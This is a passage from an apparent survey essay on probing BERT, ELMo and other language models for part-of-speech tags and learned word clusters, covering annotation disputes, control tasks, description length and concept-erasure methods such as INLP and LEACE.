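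In other cases, the guidelines settle the matter by convention. *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990) has a section on "confusing parts of speech". One Penn rule, recorded in the annotation catalogue OLiA, tags *when* as an adverb if it refers to time and as a subordinating conjunction if it means "if". A model could represent both uses of *when* well without dividing them in the same way.

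In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Christopher Manning (2011) starts from automatic taggers with an accuracy of 97.3% per word, at which only 56% of sentences are free of errors. He concludes that better machine learning can remove few of the remaining errors. According to lecture slides from UT Austin that summarise his analysis, about 58% of the errors come from unclear cases or from inconsistent or wrong tags in the hand-annotated data. One unclear case is *discontinued* in "discontinued operations", which could be an adjective or a participle. The 58% figure is approximate because the shares in the slides add up to 103%.

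Taggers also make mistakes on easy cases. Della Vedova, in *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers*, collected sentences that at least one of four standard taggers got wrong and found many of them straightforward. High accuracy on the usual test text can hide ordinary mistakes as well as disputed labels.

In *Linguistically Debatable or Just Plain Wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) asked whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have real differences of opinion. They reported that the same pairs of tags cause disagreement in different kinds of text and, to some extent, in different languages, whereas careless errors would be more random. They judged most of the disagreements to be linguistically debatable.

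These disputes are concentrated in certain kinds of words, which matters more for learned clusters than how many disputes there are. Disagreement on 4–7% of words can't explain why 70% of BERT's clusters match no Penn tag. But a cluster of words like *discontinued* and *outspoken* could easily fail the 90% rule because annotators had to divide such words between two tags.

### Whether word classes have sharp or universal boundaries

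Linguists have long disputed the categories themselves. John Robert Ross argued in *The Category Squish* (1972) that verbs, participles, adjectives and nouns lie along a continuum, with words behaving less and less like verbs towards the noun end. If he is right, any boundary between participles and adjectives is partly arbitrary, and clusters that cross it are unsurprising.

William Croft objects in *Radical Construction Grammar* (2001) that different grammatical tests pick out different classes. English adjectives can usually stand before a noun and after *is*. But *asleep* sounds wrong in "the asleep child", and *main* sounds wrong in "this reason is main". A linguist who calls both words adjectives has decided that neither test is essential. Croft concludes that word classes belong to particular constructions in particular languages. In his view, languages share typical combinations of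 meaning and use, such as referring to objects, which is typical of nouns, and predicating actions, which is typical of verbs.

Martin Haspelmath (2010) draws a related distinction in *Comparative Concepts and Descriptive Categories in Crosslinguistic Studies*. A descriptive category belongs to the grammar of one language, and the evidence for it comes from that language. A comparative concept is a definition linguists create to compare languages. They can use the concept "adjective" to compare Japanese with English without claiming that both languages have the same category.

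Others defend universal word classes. Frederick Newmeyer replied to Haspelmath that comparing grammars requires formal categories that apply across languages, and that definitions based on meaning are no easier to apply consistently. In *Lexical Categories* (2003), Mark Baker proposes formal definitions under which, in every language, verbs are the words that take a subject, nouns are the words that can refer, and adjectives do neither. If he is right, the exceptions to everyday tests for word classes are surface complications of a simple system.

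Some results for multilingual models seem to fit both the universalists' view and Croft's. The clusters that Gupta and colleagues learned from English also worked for other languages, and Brinkmann and colleagues found grammatical features that many languages share. Croft's theory predicts much the same as the universalists' does, because speakers of every language refer to objects and predicate actions. The tests also used annotation schemes meant to apply across languages, which makes agreement more likely. None of these linguists thinks that languages have nothing in common here, which is the view these findings count against.

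### Different annotations of the same sentences

If tag sets were neutral, replacing one with another should not change the conclusions about a model. Two studies from 2020 tested this with multilingual BERT by comparing schemes that annotate the same text, though neither study concerns parts of speech.

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes for semantic roles. In "Mary bought a book", Mary's role is ARG0 in PropBank, which numbers the participants of each verb. It is Agent in VerbNet, which uses one set of about 30 roles for all verbs, and Buyer in FrameNet, which defines roles separately for each type of situation.

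The researchers trained a probe to predict the role from two vectors, one for the verb and one for the participant. Each vector was a weighted mixture of all of BERT's layers, and the probe learned separate weights for the verb and the participant.

| Scheme | Role labels, English | Accuracy, English | Role labels, German | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
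| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

The three probes are similarly accurate in English, but they draw on different layers. For the participant, all three used roughly the same layers as a probe for grammatical dependencies. For the verb, the PropBank probe used those layers again, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers that are rich in information about individual words. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet define roles for groups of verbs with related meanings, so knowing the specific verb helps. A researcher who used only PropBank would conclude that BERT handles semantic roles in the same layers as syntax, while one who used only FrameNet would conclude that it handles them partly in much lower layers.

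In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the other two. Its labels were converted semi-automatically from FrameNet-style annotation, so they stayed consistent within groups of related verbs, which isn't guaranteed for English PropBank labels. Two data sets with the same name and kind of labels therefore gave different results for the same model. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since German PropBank has only ten. However, layer weights are an imperfect guide to where information is in a model, as Niu and colleagues showed for the pipeline claim.

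In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of drawing a sentence's dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a larger role. For "has chased the cat from the room", UD makes *chased* the root and attaches *room* directly to it. SUD makes *has* the root and puts *from* between *chased* and *room*.

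The probe learned a matrix B that transforms the vectors h so that their geometry matches the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the tree

A second matrix estimated each word's depth, and an algorithm built a tree from the two sets of estimates. The score is the share of words attached to the correct head. The researchers ran the test in 13 languages on multilingual BERT and versions of ELMo for each language.

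On average, UD fitted both models better than SUD. UD's score was about 4 points higher with a mixture of all BERT's layers, and the gap exceeded 10 points in the best layers for Italian and Japanese. SUD tended to fit better for Basque, and neither was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. Reducing every language's data to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest data set, barely changed the differences.

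The shape of the trees may explain much of UD's advantage, which looks like evidence that BERT organises sentences around content words. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.9 in height against 4.2 for UD. UD's advantage was larger in languages where the heights differed more (a correlation of 0.82), and there was no advantage for sentences of up to ten words. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which can adjust BERT's representations as they learn, and these did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD). The preference for UD might therefore arise because the probe is worse at recovering tall trees. Kulmizev and colleagues warn more generally against treating the annotation in a standard data set as scientific fact.

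### The model may have missed real structure

A defender of the tags can accept that annotators disagree about borderline cases and still maintain that nouns and verbs are real. Word classes let people use new words grammatically. Someone who has just heard "a wug" can say "two wugs", because the plural rule applies to nouns in general. A model that puts *Sweden* with *Swedish* may have organised its vocabulary by topic and missed this generalisation. It would then do well on common words but make grammatical mistakes with rare ones.

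Unmatched clusters alone can't show that a model doesn't represent the tagged categories, because a model can represent a property without forming clusters around it. For parts of speech, most of the other evidence suggests that models do represent them. Bondielli and colleagues' probes recovered most of the tags from LLaMA's representations, and Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 learned the behaviour of whole word classes before that of single words. A missing category is more plausible for names of laws and similar categories, which Michael and colleagues' probes did not separate, but those names are rare, so even this case is weak.

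### The tag sets may be too crude

Another view is that the model has learned distinctions that the annotators left out, and this is clearly true in places. The designers of the Penn tags removed distinctions on purpose, and no tag set in these comparisons separates percentages from money. PropBank's ARG1 is similarly broad, and Michael and colleagues' probes divided it.

More detailed tags would not solve the problem by themselves. CCG has by far the most labels, but they match far fewer of BERT's clusters than the Penn tags do. What the labels distinguish matters more than how many there are. A tag set would need a label that ignores word class to match the cluster of countries and their adjectives, and one that depends on the neighbouring words to match the decimals.

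Researchers could write such labels, as the people who annotated BERT's clusters did. But if they revised a tag set until it fit one model's clusters, the fit wouldn't be evidence that the tags were better. The tags would also depend on arbitrary clustering choices, since the groups change with the layer and the number of clusters. To improve on the Penn tags, the new labels would have to fit models and texts that weren't used to design them.

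### The two may have different purposes

A tag set can be good for annotating text, and a set of clusters good for predicting words, even if the two disagree. Michael and colleagues take this position, writing that because their aims are descriptive, there are no "normatively 'correct' categories". They compare their subclasses with annotators' labels only because people understand the labels well.

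Haspelmath's distinction between descriptive categories and comparative concepts suggests how this could work. A learned cluster is like a descriptive category, because the evidence for it comes from one model. Researchers can use a Penn tag like a comparative concept, to compare BERT with Llama without assuming that either model contains it. A match rate of 30% then measures how closely a model's clusters agree with the tags, not how good the clusters are.

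This view can be tested, although it may seem able to excuse any mismatch. If the purpose determines the categories, a model trained for the annotators' purpose should develop the annotators' categories. BERT did so when Durrani and colleagues trained it on part-of-speech tagging, while training on film reviews had the opposite effect. No such experiment supports the claim that models miss real word classes, so different purposes are the better explanation for most of the mismatch, with crude tags responsible for some of it.

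### New words for a model's categories

If models have categories of their own, researchers should coin new words for them, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their categories seem to match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the unit's category a new label, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. Calling a BERT cluster "feminine roles" or "land animal" could likewise hide differences between the model's category and the human one.

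They also argue that existing words are not enough. They concede that a long description might capture any concept, but say it is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words. English speakers can form *houseboat* and *courthouse* because they have the short word *house*. Good new words also have to be at a useful level of detail, so they do not propose naming every one of a layer's 1,000 clusters.

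Their demonstration adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. They tested one such word, meant to produce varied answers, by asking Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a given number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word raised that chance considerably.

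That experiment taught a human concept to a model. Their evidence for the opposite direction, teaching a model's concept to people, is weaker, though that direction matters more for learned clusters. They trained a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for this quality, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. The difference shows that the word captured something about the ratings, but a person still has to read the answers to work out what.

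### Discovering categories or detecting known ones

New words are useful only once someone has found a category to name. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are good at finding such categories, even though they have disappointed at detecting categories chosen in advance. In one evaluation they cite, of 113 yes/no tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's original vectors. This is unsurprising, because an SAE only approximates those vectors and can't add information to them. Bondielli and colleagues' result for parts of speech is consistent with this, since their probes did better on the original vectors.

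SAEs have succeeded on questions whose answer is a category. For instance, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. These descriptions produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods. By this reasoning, looking for a "noun" feature is a poor use of an SAE, and it would be better to list the features that are active on nouns and ask how they differ.

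Peng, Movva and colleagues call a category "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it has a name. "Surprise," for example, counts as unknown if nobody expected it to predict clicks. They also acknowledge that SAEs may still be useful for known categories, where some newer results are more positive.

### Whether anyone can check a category without a name

A sceptic could object that this reasoning fails for the categories most foreign to people, such as BERT's 36 uninterpretable clusters. If nobody can say what a cluster's words have in common, nobody can tell whether a new word belongs there, and there is no more reason to think the model has found something subtle than to think the cluster is noise.

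Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a test for categories that someone can describe in ordinary language. People or a language model use the description to label new text, without the SAE, and check whether the category still predicts what it should. This test can't be applied to the 36 clusters because they have no such description.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) offer a test that depends less on human understanding. They trained a new word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms of it, one of which was *lack*. When they replaced the new word with *lack* and asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call *lack* a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity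 in both models, though no English speaker uses it that way.

They call this check plug-in evaluation. It also shows when a model's account of a word is poor. Across seven concepts, the trained words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the target. Gemma's longer descriptions of the words closed 83%, but the first synonym it gave closed only 25%.

The test confirms that two expressions have the same effect on a model, so it can check a category that people find opaque, but it doesn't make the category clearer. The researchers could run it only because they already knew to measure the length of the answers. For an unnamed cluster of words, they would first have to find some behaviour that depends on it.

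People can sometimes learn a category from examples before they have a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe a study in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts that the chess program AlphaZero used but human players did not, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The same approach would work for BERT's uninterpretable clusters. Researchers could show people half of a cluster's words, in their sentences, and test whether those people can find the rest. If people do better than chance, the cluster has a property they can detect, even if they can't name it. If they don't, the cluster could still be real, but the evidence would have to come from finding the same group in other models or repeated training runs.

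## What probing results mean when the labels do not fit

Only about 30% of the clusters in BERT's last layer match a Penn part-of-speech tag, so it seems odd that the taggers Sajjad and colleagues built on BERT tagged 96.7% of words correctly.

Part of the explanation is that those taggers are fine-tuned models, not probes. Durrani and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on tagging reorganises its clusters around the tags, so the 96.7% comes from a changed model.

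Training a probe does not change the model's weights. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the last layer of uncased BERT. The probe tagged 89.5% of words correctly with 45 fine tags and 92.3% with 12 coarse ones, while always guessing the most common tag would get 13% and 32%. Sajjad and colleagues used different texts, so the seven-point gap between this 89.5% and their 96.7% is only a rough measure of what fine-tuning adds.

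That still leaves a gap between 89.5% of words and 30% of clusters. The strict 90% rule accounts for some of it, as it did for mBERT. The rest exists because a probe and a clustering algorithm measure different things.

### Why a probe can succeed where clusters fail

The words *Sweden*, *Swedish*, *France* and *French* can show this if each vector has one coordinate for word class and one for country.

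| Word | Word-class coordinate | Country coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| *Sweden* | 0.1 | 1 |
| *Swedish* | −0.1 | 1 |
| *France* | 0.1 | −1 |
| *French* | −0.1 | −1 |

Word class accounts for only 1% of the variation here, which is in the range that *Everyone Was Right* reports for the general difference between nouns and verbs. As before, sorting the words into two clusters would group them by country, and neither cluster would match a Penn tag. A linear probe can use only the first coordinate, labeling a word a noun if that coordinate is positive. This rule is right for all four words, and it would still be right if those coordinates were 0.001 and −0.001.

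Real occurrences of a word vary around such points. If this variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along the word-class direction, and nouns and adjectives are equally common, the accuracy of the rule is

accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the two classes along that direction, σ is the noise along it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the accuracy is 97.7%. The distance between countries doesn't appear in the formula, because a probe's success depends only on how d compares with σ. The clusters depend on how d compares with every other difference between the words.

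A probe can therefore recover tags from a model even if the model does not group words by tag. Its accuracy can reach 100% when no cluster passes the 90% rule. If every cluster did pass, though, the tags would have to be recoverable, because giving each word its cluster's most common tag would be right at least 90% of the time.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers have refined probing several times, mostly out of concern that a probe might learn the tags by itself instead of finding them in the representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random tags. This is the control that Bondielli and colleagues later used for SAE features, in which each word keeps one arbitrary tag and a probe can only memorise the pairs. The measure is

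selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
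| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags but makes the probe far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags.

Selectivity can't show whether a tag is one of the model's own categories. In the four-word example, a probe for word class and a probe for country both score 100%. Their control tasks are also identical, since both assign two random labels to the same four words. The two properties therefore have the same selectivity, although only one determines the clusters.

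### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the worry about a probe learning the task rests on a false distinction. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's errors can only make the estimate of the remaining uncertainty too high, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Selectivity leads to the opposite advice. Pimentel and colleagues also object that a lookup table would solve a control task almost perfectly, so selectivity penalises probes for memorising words, which is part of knowing a language.

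"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) casts doubt on probing itself. Its main result is that BERT's vectors contain as much information about the tags as the sentence does. They can't contain more, because BERT computes them from the sentence. They can't contain less, because two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much English sentences reveal about their tags, and nothing about BERT.

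To put their estimates in context, they calculated how much a representation adds to knowledge of the word alone:

gain = H(T | word) − H(T | R)

For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits with a fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs, and to 0.23 bits with multilingual BERT. BERT's gain over fastText is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 4.2% worse than fastText's. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates mean that the probes, with limited training data, failed to extract all the available information.

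*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that scrambling the tags and stripping information from the representations are equivalent controls, as long as the control is random.

Mutual information can't identify a model's own categories, because BERT's vectors in principle contain all the information a sentence gives about any label that depends on it. This includes arbitrary labels, such as whether the next word has an even number of letters. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a measure.

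### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do offer one. Imagine two people who both have the representations of a text, but only one of whom has the tags and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block of tags without compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this with more and more data. The total cost is

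L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(tags in block i + 1 | their vectors), summed over the blocks after the first

K is the number of tags, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_i is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. A tag takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate after seeing few examples.

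In a second version, the sender transmits the trained probe as well as the tags, so a complicated probe takes more bits to send. The two versions gave similar results. The table shows the second version's results for ELMo, in thousands of bits for about 950,000 words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
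| 0 (context-free) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Accuracy alone is misleading for ELMo's word vectors at layer 0. The probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, even though the random tags take over 60% more bits to encode. The random tags also need a larger probe. After training had removed unnecessary units, the probe for the real tags had 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

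Of these refinements, description length is the most sensitive to how a model organises words. In the four-word example, the word-class coordinates are a tenth the size of the country coordinates, so a linear probe needs weights ten times as large to be equally confident about word class. A code that favours small weights would therefore need more bits to send word class than country.

Description length can't identify the model's own categories, because coarse labels tend to score better. Sending the label "number" for every decimal takes fewer bits than also saying which ones are percentages and which are sums of money, even though BERT separates the two. A tag set with only one tag would take no bits. Like the other measures, description length applies only to labels that a researcher has thought to supply.

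### Errors caused by labels that don't fit

If a label doesn't match how a model organises words, a probe may find only a proxy for it, and researchers can wrongly credit the model with the category. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. A linear probe on its output got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The random network had learned nothing about grammar in context, but its output still identified each word, which is usually enough to predict the tag.

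A probe can also construct its own proxy for a label. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the probe, not ELMo, created the combined category.

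A broad label can hide a finer distinction. BERT separates percentages from amounts of money, for example, but the tag CD (cardinal number) covers both. In BERT ConceptNet, Dalvi and colleagues assigned 5,001 decimals to the percentage cluster and 4,568 to the money cluster. Because the split is nearly even, a perfect probe for CD would miss almost one bit of information per decimal about which cluster it belongs to.

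Researchers can also attribute a category to the wrong layer. Linear probes find parts of speech slightly more accurately in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more. Code length, like accuracy, favours the first layer. But Voita and Titov found that the more accurate layer changed with the random starting point of their probe's training, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the layers. A part-of-speech tag depends partly on the word and partly on its context, so there may be no single layer for parts of speech. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that the choice of annotation scheme can also change which layer appears to encode semantic roles.

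#### How many neurons a category needs

The same problem affects single neurons, the individual positions in a model's vectors. Dalvi and colleagues compared a narrow category from BERT's clusters, Muslim names, with the semantic tag for persons. They ranked neurons by their weights in a linear probe, then found the smallest set that could identify each category. This took 19 neurons for the names and 74 for the person tag.

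They take this to suggest that categories from BERT's own clusters lead to more specialised neurons. If so, a researcher who looked only for "person" would attribute 74 neurons to one category when many of them may serve narrower ones. This interpretation may be right, but the two tests also differed in several other ways.

- **Source of the labels.** People annotated the person tag. The label for Muslim names comes from BERT ConceptNet, so a classifier assigned it using BERT's own vectors. It is not surprising that another linear classifier could find these words again with few neurons.
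- **Variety of words.** The 2,748 examples of Muslim names contain only 106 different words, an average of 26 occurrences each. If the same words appeared in the training and test data, the probe could have memorised them.
- **Negative examples.** The researchers drew the negative examples at random. Few of these are likely to have been names, so the probe may have needed only to recognise names in general.

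A fairer test would use the same source of labels and the same amount of data for both categories. It would also compare Muslim names with other names and keep the test words out of the training data. Dalvi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

Neuron counts also depend on the axes of the vectors. Rotating the four word vectors by 45 degrees would preserve all the distances between them, so the clusters and the accuracy of the best linear probe would stay the same. But the word-class direction would then involve two neurons instead of one.

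### Erasing a category to see whether the model needs it

The measures so far do not show whether a model uses a category. Elazar and colleagues tested this for BERT by using iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the information that predicts a tag, then measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the tag from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, leaving the rest of each vector as it was.
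3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it is at most one point better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Removing directions can damage a model whatever information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word when it could see the word and when the word was hidden, as in training.

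| Property removed | Word | Directions removed, of 768 | Before | Random directions | Property's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 fine parts of speech | visible | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| 12 coarse parts of speech | visible | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | visible | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| 45 fine parts of speech | hidden | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
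| 12 coarse parts of speech | hidden | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |

The results for coarse parts of speech are the most convincing. When the words were visible, removing part-of-speech information caused a 32-point drop, compared with 4 points for removing random directions. The larger drop for fine tags is harder to interpret, because INLP removed three quarters of the vector and removing random directions alone caused a 38-point drop.

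A probe recovered information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. So information can be recoverable from that layer even if word prediction doesn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

#### Which words suffer

Removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT mainly hurt its predictions of function words. Its accuracy on hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. For nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as *and* with *rotate*.

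When the researchers removed only the distinction between nouns and all other words, overall accuracy dropped by 1.2 points, barely more than when they removed random directions (up to 0.9 points). Removing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered it by 5.9 points.

This pattern helps explain the clusters in BERT's last layer. Dalvi and colleagues' sample left out function words, the words for which part of speech matters most. Among the content words they kept, other properties may be more useful than part of speech for predicting a word.

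#### Less destructive methods

INLP often removes far more than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues proposed a more economical method in 2023, called LEACE. It makes the smallest change to the vectors that satisfies this condition:

average vector of the words with tag t = average vector of all words, for every tag t

Once all the tags have the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the tag better with the vectors than without them. The averages of 45 tags differ in at most 44 directions, so LEACE has to change at most 44, while INLP removed at least 585.

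*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments on BERT with hidden words. In two of its tests, random LEACE-style changes left accuracy at 56.5% and 56.6%, close to the original 57.0%, while random INLP-style removal reduced it to 9.2% and 4.7%. Erasing linguistic properties reduced accuracy to 48.2% and 37.6% with LEACE, and to 17.0% and 13.9% with INLP. The properties still matter, but most of the damage in the INLP tests seems to have come from the method. The same is probably true of the steep drop for fine parts of speech.

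#### Why damage doesn't prove that the model uses the tag

Even a precise method such as LEACE removes everything that is correlated with the tag. Suppose a model represents only whether a word concerns food (+1) or travel (−1), not its word class. In the sample, 90% of the nouns are about food and 90% of the adjectives are about travel. The average is then 0.8 for nouns and −0.8 for adjectives, and a probe can tell nouns from adjectives with 90% accuracy from topic alone. To make the averages equal, LEACE has to remove the topic entirely. The model's predictions then get much worse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model relies on the difference between nouns and adjectives.

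To check for this, Elazar and colleagues give the correct tag back to the model, retrain the step that predicts words, and see whether accuracy recovers. With visible words, it returned to 97% for coarse parts of speech and 93% for fine ones. But in the food example, the tag would let the model guess the topic correctly 90% of the time, so accuracy would largely recover even though the model never used the tag. The figures also slightly overstate the recovery, because adding the tag and retraining improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even if nothing was removed. Elazar and colleagues warn against strong causal conclusions, since a model may not represent parts of speech separately from other properties.

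A lack of damage after removal is also inconclusive, because INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may recover the category from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after removal from a later layer.

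Removing label information from a model does not always do the most damage at the layer where a probe predicts the label best. When the words were visible, probes recovered coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did by far the most damage at layer 11. When the words were hidden, removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The pipeline account places parts of speech in the early layers, so only the damage around layer 3 agrees with it.

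#### Comparing tags with the model's own clusters

As a more direct test, researchers could sort the vectors into 45 learned clusters and erase the differences between the clusters' averages, then do the same for the 45 human tags, starting from the same vectors. If the model relies more on its own groups than on the tags, erasing the clusters should hurt its performance more.

The comparison needs to control for how much variation each erasure removes. In the four-word example, erasing country removes 99% of the variation and erasing word class removes 1%, so erasing country would probably do more damage even if both mattered equally per unit of variation. The random directions should therefore match each erasure in both their number and the amount of variation they remove.

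Erasing the tag only within clusters would also help, for example by removing the difference between nouns and adjectives from a cluster containing both *Sweden* and *Swedish*. If the model then confused *Sweden* with *Swedish* but not with *France*, this would be good evidence that it uses word class as well as country. If it made many kinds of errors, the erasure probably removed other properties too.

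### A procedure for probing studies

A study that wants to say something about a model's own categories could combine these methods.

1. **Use several sets of labels.** Include at least two annotation schemes, in fine and coarse versions. For numbers, this could mean the tag CD, the semantic tags, and separate labels for percentages and money.
2. **Probe the frozen model with lexical controls.** Compare the probe's results with those for context-free vectors, an untrained network and random tags. Keep some words out of the training data entirely, and report separate scores for words that can have more than one tag. Report description length as well as accuracy.
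3. **Cluster the same vectors without labels.** Try several numbers of clusters, and measure both how pure the clusters are and how completely they cover each tag.
4. **Examine the clusters that match nothing.** If people can describe one, turn the description into a new label and test it on new text, starting from the second step.
5. **Erase each label and measure the damage.** Use a method that changes as little as possible, with random directions and the model's own clusters for comparison. Report which words the model now gets wrong.
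6. **Repeat the analysis** at other layers and, if possible, on a second model.

The combination of results determines what the researchers can claim.

| Probe beats the lexical controls | Clusters match the label | Erasure does more damage than the controls | Reasonable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mostly | Yes | The label is close to a category that the model forms and uses |
| Yes | Rarely | Yes | The model uses information related to the label, but its main groups follow other properties |
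| Yes | Rarely | No | The information is present, with no evidence that the model uses it at this layer |
| No | Rarely | No | There is no evidence for the label at this layer |

Parts of speech in BERT's last layer come closest to the second row, and phrase boundaries to the third. The results of Bondielli and colleagues for LLaMA-3-8B include no causal test, so we can't yet tell which of these two rows they fit.
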